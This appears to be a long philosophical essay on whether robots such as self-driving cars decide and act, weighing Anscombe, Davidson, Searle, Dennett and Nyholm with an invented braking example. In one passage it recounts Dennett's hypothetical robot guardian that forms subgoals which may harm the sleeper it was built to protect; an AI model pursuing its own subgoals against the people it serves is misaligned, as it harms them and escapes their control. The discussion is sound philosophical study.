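# Do robots decide and act, and may we speak as if they do?

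## What is in dispute when someone says a robot decided something?

A robot is a machine with sensors and actuators (the parts it moves things with, such as motors, brakes and grippers) that performs tasks with some independence from moment-to-moment human control. Self-driving cars and autonomous weapons are robots in this sense. People describe what these machines do with verbs they otherwise keep for humans and animals, as in "the car decided to brake" or "the weapon chose its target." Philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about such sentences. Some think they are true, some think they are figures of speech, and some think they are misleading and that people should stop using them.

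Academic writers, as well as people in casual talk, describe robots as deciding things. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) collected examples from ethicists who write about driverless cars and automated weapons. In one, driverless cars will probably have to "make life and death decisions"; in another, the weapons "have the capacity to choose their own targets". Nyholm points out that these ethicists treat the machine as an agent, meaning something that acts rather than something that things merely happen to, and that writers in the field usually assume this without much argument. Arguing for or against this assumption first requires separating three questions that "the robot decided" raises.

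### Action, meaning and conduct

The question of action is whether the car did something when it braked, as a driver does when she presses the pedal, or whether the braking was just the outcome of processes inside it. The answer depends on what goes on in the machine and on what acting requires, not on how people talk about cars.

The question of meaning is what a speaker means by "decided". The speaker may use the word in the sense it has for a human driver, figuratively, or in some weaker sense that engineers use. The question of conduct is whether people ought to talk this way, given how it affects what listeners expect of the machine, for instance, or whom they blame after a crash.

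Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. An engineer may be convinced that a car acts no more than a lift does, yet still say in a meeting that it decided to brake, because her colleagues understand at once and the accurate version takes forty words. She denies that robots act, uses "decided" figuratively and sees nothing wrong with doing so. Someone else might think that the car really does decide, yet object when the manufacturer says so after a collision, because the sentence, though true, draws attention away from the people who set the braking threshold.

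*Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports on a symposium that the research consortium IVADO held in May 2026, where speakers separated the questions in a similar way. The computer scientist Audrey Durand noted that researchers have long spoken of "training" a model without implying that machines learn as people do. She objected less to the wording than to people inferring from similar behaviour that humans and machines work alike underneath. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi denied outright that present language models are agents, and saw the more immediate risk in people treating them as if they were. Language models are not robots, but for robots too, whether the machine is an agent is a separate question from how talk about it affects the people who hear it.

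A claim can also be literal and false. A child who believes that the car thinks things over uses "decided" literally and may well be wrong. An engineer may use "decide" to mean just "compute the options and execute the best-scoring one". The engineer's claim is then both literal and true, but a sceptic about robot action would not deny it.

Usage alone can't settle whether robots decide things. In *Artificial Agency and the Game of Semantic Extension*, Fossa recalls two remarks from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine thinking. Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of thinking machines "without expecting to be contradicted", but he also called it absurd to use a Gallup poll to find out whether machines can think. Fossa thinks speakers extend words for living things to machines because of real similarities, and that they can do this well or badly, which seems right.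 A poll could show what "decide" has come to mean, but not whether a car does what a driver does when deciding, or whether the new usage is a good one.

### What makes behaviour an action

Fire is active when it burns a log, but ants building a nest act in a sense that fire does not. A long tradition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* traces back to Plato and Aristotle, also sets apart the things people do intentionally, such as knitting a sweater. "Behaviour" covers all of these, and "action" is a narrower term. Philosophers usually put the question of how much narrower as Ludwig Wittgenstein did, by asking what is left over when we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that she raises it.

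Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which "a certain sense of the question 'Why?'" applies, namely the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting (quoted in O'Brien, *Actions and questions*). "I was startled" explains why someone knocked a cup off the table but gives no such reason. Someone who answers "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question, while someone who answers "For no particular reason" accepts it but has little to say in reply.

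Anscombe's best-known example is a man at a pump. By moving his arm up and down, he works the pump, refills a house's water supply and poisons the people who live there. These all describe the same behaviour, and if he means to poison the inhabitants, each description after the first answers the question "Why?" about the one before it. Suppose instead that he knows about the poison but, when asked why he is poisoning them, says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. Anscombe holds that this is not the kind of answer that marks an action as intentional, even though he still poisons the inhabitants.

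Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), which collects papers from 1963 onward, makes the same point with a light switch. A man flips the switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He has done one thing, which is intentional under the description "turning on the light" but not under the description "alerting the prowler". Davidson concludes that a person is the agent of an event if what he did was intentional under some description. For example, a man may spill his coffee on purpose, spill it on purpose thinking it is tea, or spill it because someone jiggles his hand. The first two spills are his actions because he meant to empty the cup, but the third is not. Yet "he spilled the coffee" is correct English in all three cases. Davidson adds that nobody has found a grammatical test for agency ("I contracted malaria" has the same form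 as "I drugged the sentry"), so the active verb in "the car braked" doesn't show whether the car acted.

On Davidson's account, someone who acts for a reason has a *primary reason*, which consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind (a want, a principle, a sense of duty) and a belief that this action is of that kind. The man wants the room lit and believes that flipping the switch will light it. Davidson also holds that the primary reason causes the action, a claim many philosophers of the time rejected. A person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. In the encyclopedia's example, Larry goes to a barber who can both cut his hair and sell him cream soda. He wants both but goes for the haircut, and the natural way to explain this is that his wish for a haircut moved him to go.

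The cause has to work in the right way, though, and no account of the right way is generally accepted. Davidson's own example is a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope, knows that loosening his grip would do it, and finds the thought so unnerving that his hands slip. His want and belief caused the slip, but it was not an action.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* distinguishes a *standard conception* of action from a *standard theory*. The conception, which Anscombe and Davidson share, explains action in terms of intentional action and ties intentional action to acting for reasons. The theory adds Davidson's causal account. Alvarez and Hyman (1998), however, argue in *Agents and their actions* that some human actions are not intentional under any description and that there are inanimate agents. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, objects that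 starting from human intentional action makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler forms. So a robot that doesn't meet the standard conception might still act in some weaker sense.

### Deciding, acting and answering for it

Acting and deciding are different. A practised driver changes gear without deciding anything, and someone who decides on Monday to see the dentist on Friday may never go. To decide is to settle what to do among alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alfred Mele holds that deciding is forming an intention, and that a person can do this intentionally. In his account, someone deciding about the dentist intends to settle whether to go, rather than to decide in favour of going.

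A *moral agent* is an agent that others can hold responsible for what it does, which requires more than the ability to act. A cat that stalks a bird acts, but nobody asks it to justify itself. Nyholm, who distinguishes several grades of agency by what a system can do, describes the extra ability as understanding criticism of one's conduct and being able to defend or change that conduct in response.

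Finally, the responsible party is whoever has to answer for a harm, and this may be someone who did nothing intentional that bears on it. Hornsby (1998), in *Philosophy of action applied to ethics and law*, mentions negligence and strict liability (liability without fault) as cases. Nyholm recounts two car crashes that raised the question of who was responsible. In February 2016 one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. That May a man died when his Tesla, in autopilot mode, ran into a truck that its sensors had missed, and Tesla maintained that the customer is always in control and responsible. Neither company had to take a view on whether its car had acted. Someone can think that robots decide without being committed to blaming them, and can want the manufacturer to pay without first proving that the car isn't an agent.

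### The engineers' "agent"

Computer scientists use the word "agent" much more freely. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, list seven definitions from the field. The broadest, from the 1995 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. Other definitions require more, such as planning, or steady progress towards goals over a long period without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that their own account does not require humanlike mental states. For example, a robot may find its way across a room without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's.

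This is a legitimate use of the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, the earliest recorded English use comes from a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where an agent is "a force capable of acting on matter". An engineer who calls a braking car an agent therefore says something true and fairly modest. The mistake comes when a reader accepts that the car is an agent in the engineer's sense, adds the philosophical claim that agents have intentions, and concludes that the car meant to brake. Facal describes this kind of shift in meaning in public discussion and sometimes in scientific writing.

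### A car, a plastic bag and some arithmetic

The following case is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A car's sensors pick up an object in the road. The software assigns a probability of 0.1 that it is a pedestrian and otherwise takes it to be a plastic bag. The engineers have given hitting a pedestrian a cost of 1,000 and hitting a bag a cost of 0. Braking costs 4, for the jolt and the delay, and avoids any collision. The software compares two figures:

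- continuing: 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100
- braking: 4

The car brakes. If the probability had been 0.001, continuing would have had an expected loss of 1, and the car would have driven on. The two options have the same expected loss when *p* × 1,000 = 4, so the threshold for braking is a probability of 0.004.

Real cars face a sequence of choices, and Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* identifies partially observed Markov decision processes as the most likely mathematics for handling it. In these models the machine has only uncertain information about the state of the road, so it keeps a probability for each possible state and picks its next move by taking many later moves into account. The invented case is one step of such a process with nearly everything else removed.

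There is a case for saying that the car decided to brake. It had alternatives, and something settled between them. The probability works rather like a belief, and the table of costs rather like a desire. Together they caused the braking, so the case has the outline of Davidson's primary reason. It also has a counterpart to the unnerved climber. If the computation had overheated a chip and the fault had locked the brakes, the same numbers would have led to the same braking, but any engineer would call that a malfunction. A thermostat can malfunction too, though, so this parallel is limited evidence that the car decided. Anyone who still thinks it did not has to say what else deciding requires.

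One candidate is content. For the engineers who read it, the figure 0.1 is about a pedestrian. Whether it is also about a pedestrian for the car depends on one's view of the mind. Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is the practice of predicting a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. If such ascriptions need only predict successfully, then according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy there is no obvious obstacle to ascribing beliefs and desires to artificial systems. Realists require the right internal states with the right contents, and on their view it is far from obvious that artificial systems have them.

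The dispute may also be about whether the robot wants anything. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, retells Anscombe's story of a shopper with a list and a detective who writes down what the shopper takes. If the list and the basket don't match, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. The car's 0.1 is like the detective's list, since new sensor readings correct it. The table of costs is more like the shopper's list, because the car's movements bring the situation on the road into line with it. But the engineers wrote that table. If one of them changed the 1,000 to 10, continuing would cost 1, and the car would drive at the object because nothing in it would resist the change. At the symposium that Facal reports, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre said that the goals of AI systems come from outside, whereas agency in the philosophical sense means pursuing one's own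 ends. Jeff Sebo warned there against holding AI to stricter standards than human beings, who are also shaped by their biology and upbringing. The origin of a goal may therefore matter less than whether the car has anything at stake in reaching it, and in this example it is hard to see what that would be.

Sandis, in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes a reason why a person did something from a reason for which they did it. If someone misses a lecture because she overslept, her oversleeping is a reason why she missed it, but not a reason for which she did. It becomes a reason for which she acts when she goes to see a doctor about it. The probability of a pedestrian is certainly a reason why the car braked. The dispute is over whether the car took that probability to count in favour of braking, and braked in light of it.

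Human drivers also brake before they have thought about anything, so a lack of deliberation doesn't explain the gap between them and the car. If deciding required conscious deliberation, much human braking wouldn't count as a decision. Defenders of the standard theory reply that such habits still serve a person's longer-term goals and intentions. The question is then whether the car has any such goals or intentions.

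So far the car has followed a rule that somebody wrote. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train a controller, engineers specify a numerical reward and the system learns from interaction which actions earn the most reward in each situation, so nobody writes down 0.004. Many robots mix the two methods. Even in the invented case, the 0.1 would probably come from a trained network, and only the costs would be written by hand. Waymo's driverless car, one of four existing systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile in 2025, relies on trained neural networks for much of its work in recognising objects and predicting where they will go.

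Learning weakens one objection to saying that a robot decided, namely that the programmer had already settled the matter, since no programmer considered this bag on this road or chose a threshold for it. New America's *The Moral Gray Space of AI Decisions* nevertheless treats a self-driving car's emergency swerve as predetermined even where the car learned it, unlike a human driver's panicked reflex. Learning makes a clearer difference to what people can find out. An engineer can read the probability at which the car will brake from a written rule, but she usually has to estimate it by running tests if the car uses a trained network.

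## What is the case for saying that robots never decide or act?

Strict denial is the view that no present robot literally decides or acts, and that people should not speak as if one did. To defend the first claim, a sceptic has to name something that every action involves and that the car lacked, since the numbers that made the car brake work rather like a belief and a desire. Philosophers have proposed inner states that mean something to the machine itself, reasons, goals of its own, a life to keep going, and the ability to answer for what it does.

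### Lent meaning

The best-known argument concerns *intentionality*, the philosophers' word for the way a thought, a sentence or a map is about something. Beliefs, fears and thirst have it, as well as intentions. John Searle explains it with three sentences in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). Someone who truly says "I am thirsty" is in a state that is about drinking. Searle calls the intentionality of that state *intrinsic*, and other philosophers call it *original*. Someone who says that her lawn is thirsty means only that it is short of water. The lawn has no intentionality, and Searle calls this case *as-if*. The French sentence for "I am very thirsty" does have intentionality, but it is *derived*, because the sentence has its meaning only through French speakers' use of it.

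The argument against robot action then takes two premises:

- Whatever acts has beliefs, desires or intentions with original intentionality.
- Nothing in a robot has original intentionality, because programmers and users supply all the meaning.
- Therefore robots do not act.

The Chinese room thought experiment supports the second premise. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagines that he, knowing no Chinese, is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching characters by their shapes. People outside pass in questions, and he uses the rules to return answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any of the Chinese. A computer that runs the same rules has nothing he lacks, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

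Critics at Yale proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know either of these things. He concludes that the robot is "simply moving about as a result of its electrical wiring and its program".

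The same argument applies to the braking car. Suppose a clerk sits in the boot. He receives slips of paper with a probability and a cost, multiplies the two, compares the result with 4, and hands back a 1 or a 0. If he hands back a 1, a motor applies the brakes. The clerk doesn't know that he is in a car or that 0.1 has anything to do with a pedestrian. He doesn't decide whether to brake, and it is hard to see how a chip that does the same sums would.

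One answer is that the clerk is only a part of the car, and the whole car decides. Searle answered the same objection to his Chinese room by supposing that the man memorises the rules and does everything in his head. The man then contains the whole system and still understands no Chinese. This reply works less well for a car, because the clerk can't take cameras and brakes into his head. Searle would say that connecting the clerk to them adds causal links without adding meaning, but that is the point in dispute.

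Searle also argues that anyone who gives up the distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality has to find minds everywhere. He quotes a pharmacology article that credits the gut with a "highly developed decision making ability", and points out that a falling stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth. This is a good argument for drawing a line somewhere, but it doesn't settle which side a robot is on.

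One could reply that a computer's intentionality is not derived, and Nanay (2006) finds this increasingly promising because some successful AI systems acquire their capacities without built-in routines. Daniel Dennett argues instead that human intentionality is derived too. He imagines someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and builds a giant robot to carry and protect the sleeper's capsule. While its owner sleeps, the robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make alliances with other robots, and it works out subsidiary goals that may harm the sleeper. If the meaning of the robot's plans is only derived because somebody built it to protect a body, then the meaning of human plans is derived too, since natural selection built human beings to carry genes.

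Searle can answer that natural selection has no purposes to give us. Dennett agrees that it has no foresight, and concludes that nobody has the underived meaning that Searle describes. The comparison seems to show that something designed can have real beliefs, but it does not show that any car on the road has them.

Some philosophers, called *dispositionalists*, reject the demand for something behind the behaviour. As *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) explains, they judge whether an AI system believes or intends something by how it tends to act. Searle thinks behaviour is irrelevant to what a mental state is, so he and the dispositionalists disagree about minds in general, not about robots in particular. But even a dispositionalist may hesitate to say that the car believes someone is in the road. The car does little with the information besides brake, whereas a person with that belief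 would also shout, feel relief when the figure turned out to be a bag, and mention it later.

Recent sceptics still rely on Searle's distinction. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that the apparent intentionality of language models is derived and not intrinsic. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, more cautiously suggest that artificial agents lack genuine agency because they "are not known to have mental states as historically discussed". But if we don't know whether a machine has beliefs, we have reason to suspend judgement about its agency rather than deny it.

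Derived meaning is real meaning, as Searle insists. A map of California is literally about California. The car's 0.1 may therefore be literally about a pedestrian in the same way, without meaning anything to the car.

### Acting for a reason

If a woman misses a lecture because she overslept, oversleeping is the reason why she missed it, but not a reason for which she missed it. Sandis grants that there are reasons why robots behave as they do. Their programming supplies what he calls structuring causes, and events around them supply triggering causes. He then asks whether a robot can also act for reasons. A sceptic can argue that it cannot, because anything that acts must take some consideration to count in favour of what it does. A robot's program and surroundings explain all its movements without the robot taking anything to count in favour of them, so the sceptic concludes that the robot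 moves but does not act.

But physiology may also explain all of a driver's movements. Nerve signals make her foot press the pedal, yet nobody infers that she braked for no reason. On Davidson's account, her reasons are among the causes. A complete causal explanation of the car's movements therefore does not settle whether it brakes for a reason, and the sceptic needs a separate argument that the car takes nothing as a reason to brake.

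Sceptics often say that robots merely act in accordance with reasons, rather than for them, as *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) notes in a survey of the debate about moral agency. A car that runs out of fuel and happens to roll to a halt at a red light has stopped in accordance with a reason. But a self-driving car that stops because its camera detected the red light has done more than that, since it would have driven on if the light had been green.

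Defenders of machine agency build on this sort of sensitivity. *Against Coercion* (2026) borrows a condition from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza called *weak reasons-responsiveness*. Roughly, an agent meets it if, in at least some other situation, the mechanism that produces its behaviour would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. Without the word "recognise", a thermostat would qualify, because it would have stayed off in a warmer room. *Against Coercion* also requires artificial systems to update an internal model of the world and change course in line with both facts and norms. It suggests that present language models arguably show some of this, since they could not handle demanding conversations without tracking what their users want, and asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons could not respond to its own.

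One answer is that keeping track of a reason is different from having it. A pickpocket knows why his victim wants to keep the wallet, but knowing this doesn't make him want to leave it alone. To have its own reasons, a machine would presumably have to want something.

The sceptic can also set the standard for action too high. *Against Coercion* describes reasons-responsiveness as a capacity to think and plan explicitly in terms of reasons, and distinguishes it from many animals' pursuit of food and safety. As far as anyone can tell, a cat stalking a bird doesn't think about reasons at all, yet it acts. If wanting and seeing the bird are enough for the cat to act, the standard for a robot should be no higher, and the remaining doubt is whether the robot wants or sees anything.

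Some denials are only about moral reasons. Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, argues that present and near-future robots cannot act for moral considerations, and that even the simple tasks they share with people are only analogous to joint action. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object to autonomous weapons partly because a weapon could not act for the right reasons. A warehouse robot that cannot act for moral reasons could still pick up a box for a non-moral reason. People who think that no machine could respond to moral reasons often cite machines' lack of consciousness. Semler, in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that neither action nor responsiveness to moral reasons requires consciousness.

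### Goals from outside

In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) argues that AI systems do not decide or act, because they only carry out purposes that people give them. Rehak holds that agency implies an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a possible alternative outcome, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. AI systems receive their "intentions" from outside and behave deterministically, except where developers have deliberately built in some randomness, as with ChatGPT. When a system fails to serve its purpose, manufacturers and operators adjust it, as they would a tool.

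Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, reports that philosophers typically expect an agent to have deliberated about goals it determines itself, whereas other people define the goals of the computer scientists' agents. (Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, draws a practical conclusion from the same fact, that robots are things we own and should treat as such.) The argument runs:

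- An agent pursues ends of its own, and what it does is up to it.
- People choose a robot's ends, and their design settles what it does.
- Therefore a robot is not an agent.

Sebo points out that biology and upbringing shape people too, which is a problem for this argument. A careful driver got her concern for pedestrians from her parents, a temperament she was born with and perhaps a frightening film at school. If a goal that comes from outside can't be one's own, hers isn't either. An essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues, in reply to the philosopher John Sullins, that humans are not "programmed" as robots are, and connects intentional states with the biology of the brain. That may be right, but then the argument depends on biology and no longer on where the goals came from.

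A better difference between the driver and the car is how each responds when someone tries to change a goal it already has. If someone told the driver tomorrow that pedestrians no longer matter, her sympathy, her fear of prison and her memory of a friend in hospital would all count against it. An engineer who rewrites the car's table of costs meets no such resistance. This supports the sceptic's case about present cars. But the difference lies in how a goal connects to everything else in the system, and a robot with a great many connected goals might resist too, wherever they came from. A bus driver follows a route that the company chose, for passengers the company wants, but she is still the one who drives the bus. She has taken on the goal for reasons of her own, such as her wages. A robot has no wages to work for, so the sceptic can fairly ask what it would mean for a robot to take on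 a goal.

Rehak's remarks on determinism and randomness are less persuasive. If neither behaviour that follows strictly from a system's make-up nor random behaviour is agency, it is hard to see how a brain could produce agency. Philosophers have long raised the same problem about human free will. Keshet's version of the point is narrower and stronger. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*. Keshet argues that this kind of variability doesn't amount to choice or authorship, and this seems right, since tossing a coin doesn't make it an agent. But the car's behaviour in the example wasn't random, and anyone who thinks the car decided will point to its comparison of the two options. Keshet's main claim is also about more than plain action. He denies that language models have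 the agency that moral responsibility requires, which involves standing behind what one does as one's own commitment, and cats act without doing that.

Learned behaviour challenges the claim that design settles what a robot does. Suppose engineers reward a delivery robot for arriving quickly. After some weeks of training, it waits by the lift until a person comes, because people can press the buttons and it can't. No engineer thought of this. Rehak considers behaviour that no designer planned, mentions the high-frequency trading crashes of 2012, and attributes such behaviour to complex randomness or error. But the robot waits by the lift because waiting works, so its behaviour is neither random nor an error. Calling it an error would mean only that the engineers wanted something else.

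The sceptic can fall back on a weaker claim, that the engineers caused the behaviour by choosing the reward and the training. That is true, but parents also cause much of what their children do, and the children still act. *Machine Intentions* gives a more careful version, that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even when the results surprise the designer. The paper also says that AI researchers sometimes have good reason to push back against sceptics, and presents this as an example. Still, surprise alone is poor evidence of agency. Bridges have swayed in ways their engineers never expected, and a swaying bridge isn't acting. It would be better evidence if the delivery robot gave up on the lift and tried the ramp once people stopped coming.

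### Something at stake

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde start from living things rather than human reasons. They set three conditions for agency, which a bacterium swimming towards sugar meets. First, an agent must make itself an individual through its own activity, as the bacterium does by building and repairing the membrane that separates it from the water. Second, it must regulate its exchanges with its surroundings, which the bacterium does by swimming instead of drifting. Third, its activity must be able to succeed or fail by a standard of its own, as the bacterium's does because it needs the sugar to survive.

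A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low looks as if it is feeding, but it can sit in a cupboard for a year and still work perfectly well, whereas a bacterium that stops taking in energy falls apart. A factory made the vacuum cleaner's casing, a technician replaces its brushes, and the clean floor matters to the household. If agents must keep themselves in existence and act by standards that arise from doing so, then neither the vacuum cleaner nor any self-driving car is an agent. This argument explains better than the appeal to outside goals why it seems odd to say that the car wanted to avoid the pedestrian, because hitting her would do nothing bad to the car except dent it, and somebody else would pay for the repair.

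Hunger strikers act against their own survival, but Barandiaran and his co-authors can accept this, because they don't require every act to serve survival. They require only that the agent's standards grow out of a being that maintains itself. A more serious objection is that this conflates maintaining oneself with having something at stake. Searle imagines engineers who learn how to make factory robots slightly conscious, because conscious ones sort parts better, and who then find that the robots are miserable. Nothing in the story requires the robots to repair themselves or find their own energy. If the story is coherent, as Searle thinks it is, something can matter to a machine that does nothing to keep itself going. Conversely, a bacterium maintains itself, but it isn't obvious that anything matters to it. Searle says he has no idea whether even snails are conscious.

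A defender of the view that robots never decide or act can require either that an agent maintain itself or that it have something at stake. The first requirement is clear and testable, but it needs further support, because it is not obvious why a machine that pursues goals skilfully should also have to build its own casing. The second is easier to accept, but staying alive is only one way to meet it.

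### Agency and responsibility

*Moral agency without responsibility?* (Alexis Fritz and others, 2020) argues that the terms "moral agent" and "moral agency" should apply only to human beings. It criticises philosophers of technology who make computers part of moral agency, and calls for separate words for what people do and what computers cause, so that human responsibility is not overlooked. A sceptic about robot action can then argue that robots are not agents, because agents are responsible for what they do and robots cannot be responsible for anything. Robillard similarly links agency to responsibility when he argues that an autonomous weapon is either not an agent, in which case people answer for what it does, or an agent that must answer for itself.

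The conclusion follows, but the first premise is false of agents in general. A two-year-old who throws a cup on the floor has acted, though nobody holds her responsible as they would an adult. The same is true of a dog that digs up a flower bed. Spiegel, drawing on Dennett, describes infants and complex animals as intentional agents that are not moral agents, and suggests that people could regard artificial agents in a similar way. The sceptic may reply that children are on their way to becoming responsible, but this is not true of dogs.

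If "agent" means "moral agent", the first premise is plausible, but the argument shows only that robots are not moral agents. Fritz and co-authors are mostly concerned with that claim, which may well be correct. Porter, in a doctoral thesis, concludes that today's systems do not meet the condition of agency that responsibility requires, but that it is coherent and physically possible for some system to meet it. Even if a car does not meet that condition, it could still have decided to brake.

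The argument probably appeals to people who worry that robots will be used as an excuse. Rehak says that describing AI systems as independent agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build, buy and use them. That is a good reason to be careful with the word "agent", but it isn't evidence about whether the car did anything.

### Which robots, and what else?

The arguments differ a good deal in how much they rule out, and some would exclude things that most people think of as agents. Companies are a useful test case, since people say every day that a company has decided something.

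| Ground for denial | Which robots it excludes | Does it exclude animals? | Does it exclude companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lent meaning | Any robot whose claim to a mind rests on its program alone | Not dogs or apes; fleas are a doubtful case | Yes, if members supply all the meaning |
| No acting for reasons | Present ones, if they take nothing to favour what they do | Many, if reasons must be explicit | No, if the board's reasons count as the company's |
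| Goals from outside | Every robot that people build, if origin alone matters | Only if evolution counts as outside | Yes, if founders and owners count as outside |
| No self-maintenance | Those that do not sustain themselves, including present cars | No, and it admits bacteria | Unclear |
| No responsibility | Those that cannot answer for what they do | Yes | No, if legal liability is enough |

Hardly any of this supports the claim that robots will never decide or act. Searle thinks a machine could think if it duplicated the causal powers of a brain, perhaps with a different chemistry, and he denies only that running a program is enough. Rehak limits the denial to systems short of artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a human being's. The three conditions that Barandiaran and his co-authors set don't require an agent to have grown rather than been built. The argument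 that a robot's goals come from outside it could cover every robot people will ever build, but only if the origin of a goal is decisive, and then it is hard to exempt people. *Machine Intentions* describes another general argument, that intentions have features no computer model could capture. This would exclude every computer-controlled robot if someone could show what those features are.

The arguments also conflict over what else counts as an agent. If self-maintenance makes something an agent, bacteria are agents, yet Searle is unwilling to say that even a flea has a mind. If agents must be able to bear responsibility, a cat is not an agent but an oil company may be. A sceptic can't simply combine the arguments, because accepting them all in full leaves very few agents, possibly only adult human beings.

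Companies are the hardest case for the argument that robots don't decide because their goals come from outside. Founders and shareholders set a company's purposes, and managers change them when it suits the owners, yet few people object to "the company decided to close the factory". Someone who accepts that sentence but rejects "the car decided to brake" needs to explain the difference. The obvious explanation is that people inside the company made the decision, while nobody inside the car decided to brake.

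## What is the case that some robots do decide and act?

Philip Pettit, a philosopher who holds that companies and other groups can be agents, uses a very simple robot to show how little agency requires. The robot moves around a room looking for objects of a certain shape, puts any it finds in a bucket, and otherwise keeps looking. Pettit counts this as a simple kind of agency because the robot pursues a goal in a way that responds to its surroundings. Nobody inside the robot decides to pick anything up, but a cat can decide to stalk a bird without anybody inside it making that decision.

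The example suggests a *functional account* of agency, on which a thing is an agent if it performs certain functions, such as pursuing goals using representations of its surroundings. Nyholm builds on Pettit's robot in this way. Nyholm does not object in principle to asking, as Anscombe and Davidson do, under what description behaviour is intentional, but thinks that with robots it is better to start with what they can do.

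### Four grades of agency

Nyholm calls what Pettit's robot does *basic* agency, which is pursuing goals on the basis of representations within a limited domain. As far as the example shows, the robot can do nothing else and would be useless in another setting. *Principled* agency adds rules about how the agent may pursue its goals. A footballer, for example, wants the ball in the net but may not carry it there. If a referee is watching, the footballer's agency is also *supervised and deferential*, meaning that some authority can stop the agent or take over from it. *Responsible* agency adds the ability to respond to criticism, which moral agents have and cats lack. A responsible agent may hold to its position when criticized, so it deals with its critics on more or less equal terms.

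An automated car has basic agency on these definitions, because it uses its sensors and an internal model of the road to reach a destination. It follows traffic rules strictly, so its agency is principled. It is also supervised and deferential, since either the person in the car can take over or the engineers monitor and update it. But the car cannot discuss the reasons for and against what it did, so it is not a responsible agent. A small child crosses the room to get her toys, follows her parents' rules and answers to them, but probably can't yet argue about the merits of what she does the way an adult can. Nyholm therefore puts the car closer to the child than to the adult, but notes that the child can do far more kinds of things and will soon learn to give reasons.

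The comparison is fair in that both the car and the child pursue goals within rules, and someone watches over both. But the child also wants her toys, and cries if she can't have them. None of the four definitions depends on such wants, so a sceptic who thinks an agent must have something at stake can accept the comparison and still deny that the car acts.

The braking car from the invented example has basic agency, because it keeps its expected loss low based on an estimated probability of a pedestrian. Its table of losses isn't a set of rules in Nyholm's sense, because a large enough loss on one side always outweighs a loss on the other. A ban on mounting the pavement regardless of the figures would be a rule. A real car that obeys traffic law also has principled agency, though Nyholm thinks it exercises this in collaboration with people, not on its own.

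All of this depends on what "goal" and "representation" mean. If having goals and representations requires original intentionality, Searle's objection applies to Pettit's robot as much as to any other. Daniel Dennett has offered an influential account of both terms that doesn't require it.

### Useful beliefs and real ones

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do, such as whether a driverless car will brake. From the *physical stance*, we work out from currents, pressures and friction that the car's brake pads will close. From the *design stance*, we rely on what engineers built the car to do, which is to brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 0.004. From the *intentional stance*, we expect the car to brake because it thinks someone may be in the road and wants to avoid hitting them. A cyclist at a junction who sees the car slow down and thinks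 "it's seen me" is taking the intentional stance, and she doesn't need to know anything about the software to do so.

Does the success of such predictions show that the car believes anything? In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. On the realist view, having a belief is like having a virus. There is a fact about what is inside the person, and observers make better or worse guesses about it. On the view he calls interpretationism, having a belief is more like having style or talent.

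Dennett argues that interpretationism does not make belief a matter of the observer's taste or limitations, because treating people as believers reveals objective patterns in their behaviour. *The intentional stance*, a course page at Lancaster University, presents his example of Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They have no need to treat people as believers, but they would miss these patterns, which are visible only from the intentional stance. The same is true, on a small scale, of the car. It would brake for a child in a red coat, a man with a pram or a cyclist who had fallen off, although each produces different pixels and different currents. Someone who followed only the currents could predict each case without noticing what the cases had in common.

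So the ascription isn't arbitrary, but we may still be crediting the wrong thing with a belief. Suppose a woman in an office drives the car by remote control. The pattern looks the same from the pavement, and we can predict it just as well from the intentional stance, but once people learn about her, they will say that she, not the car, saw the pedestrian.

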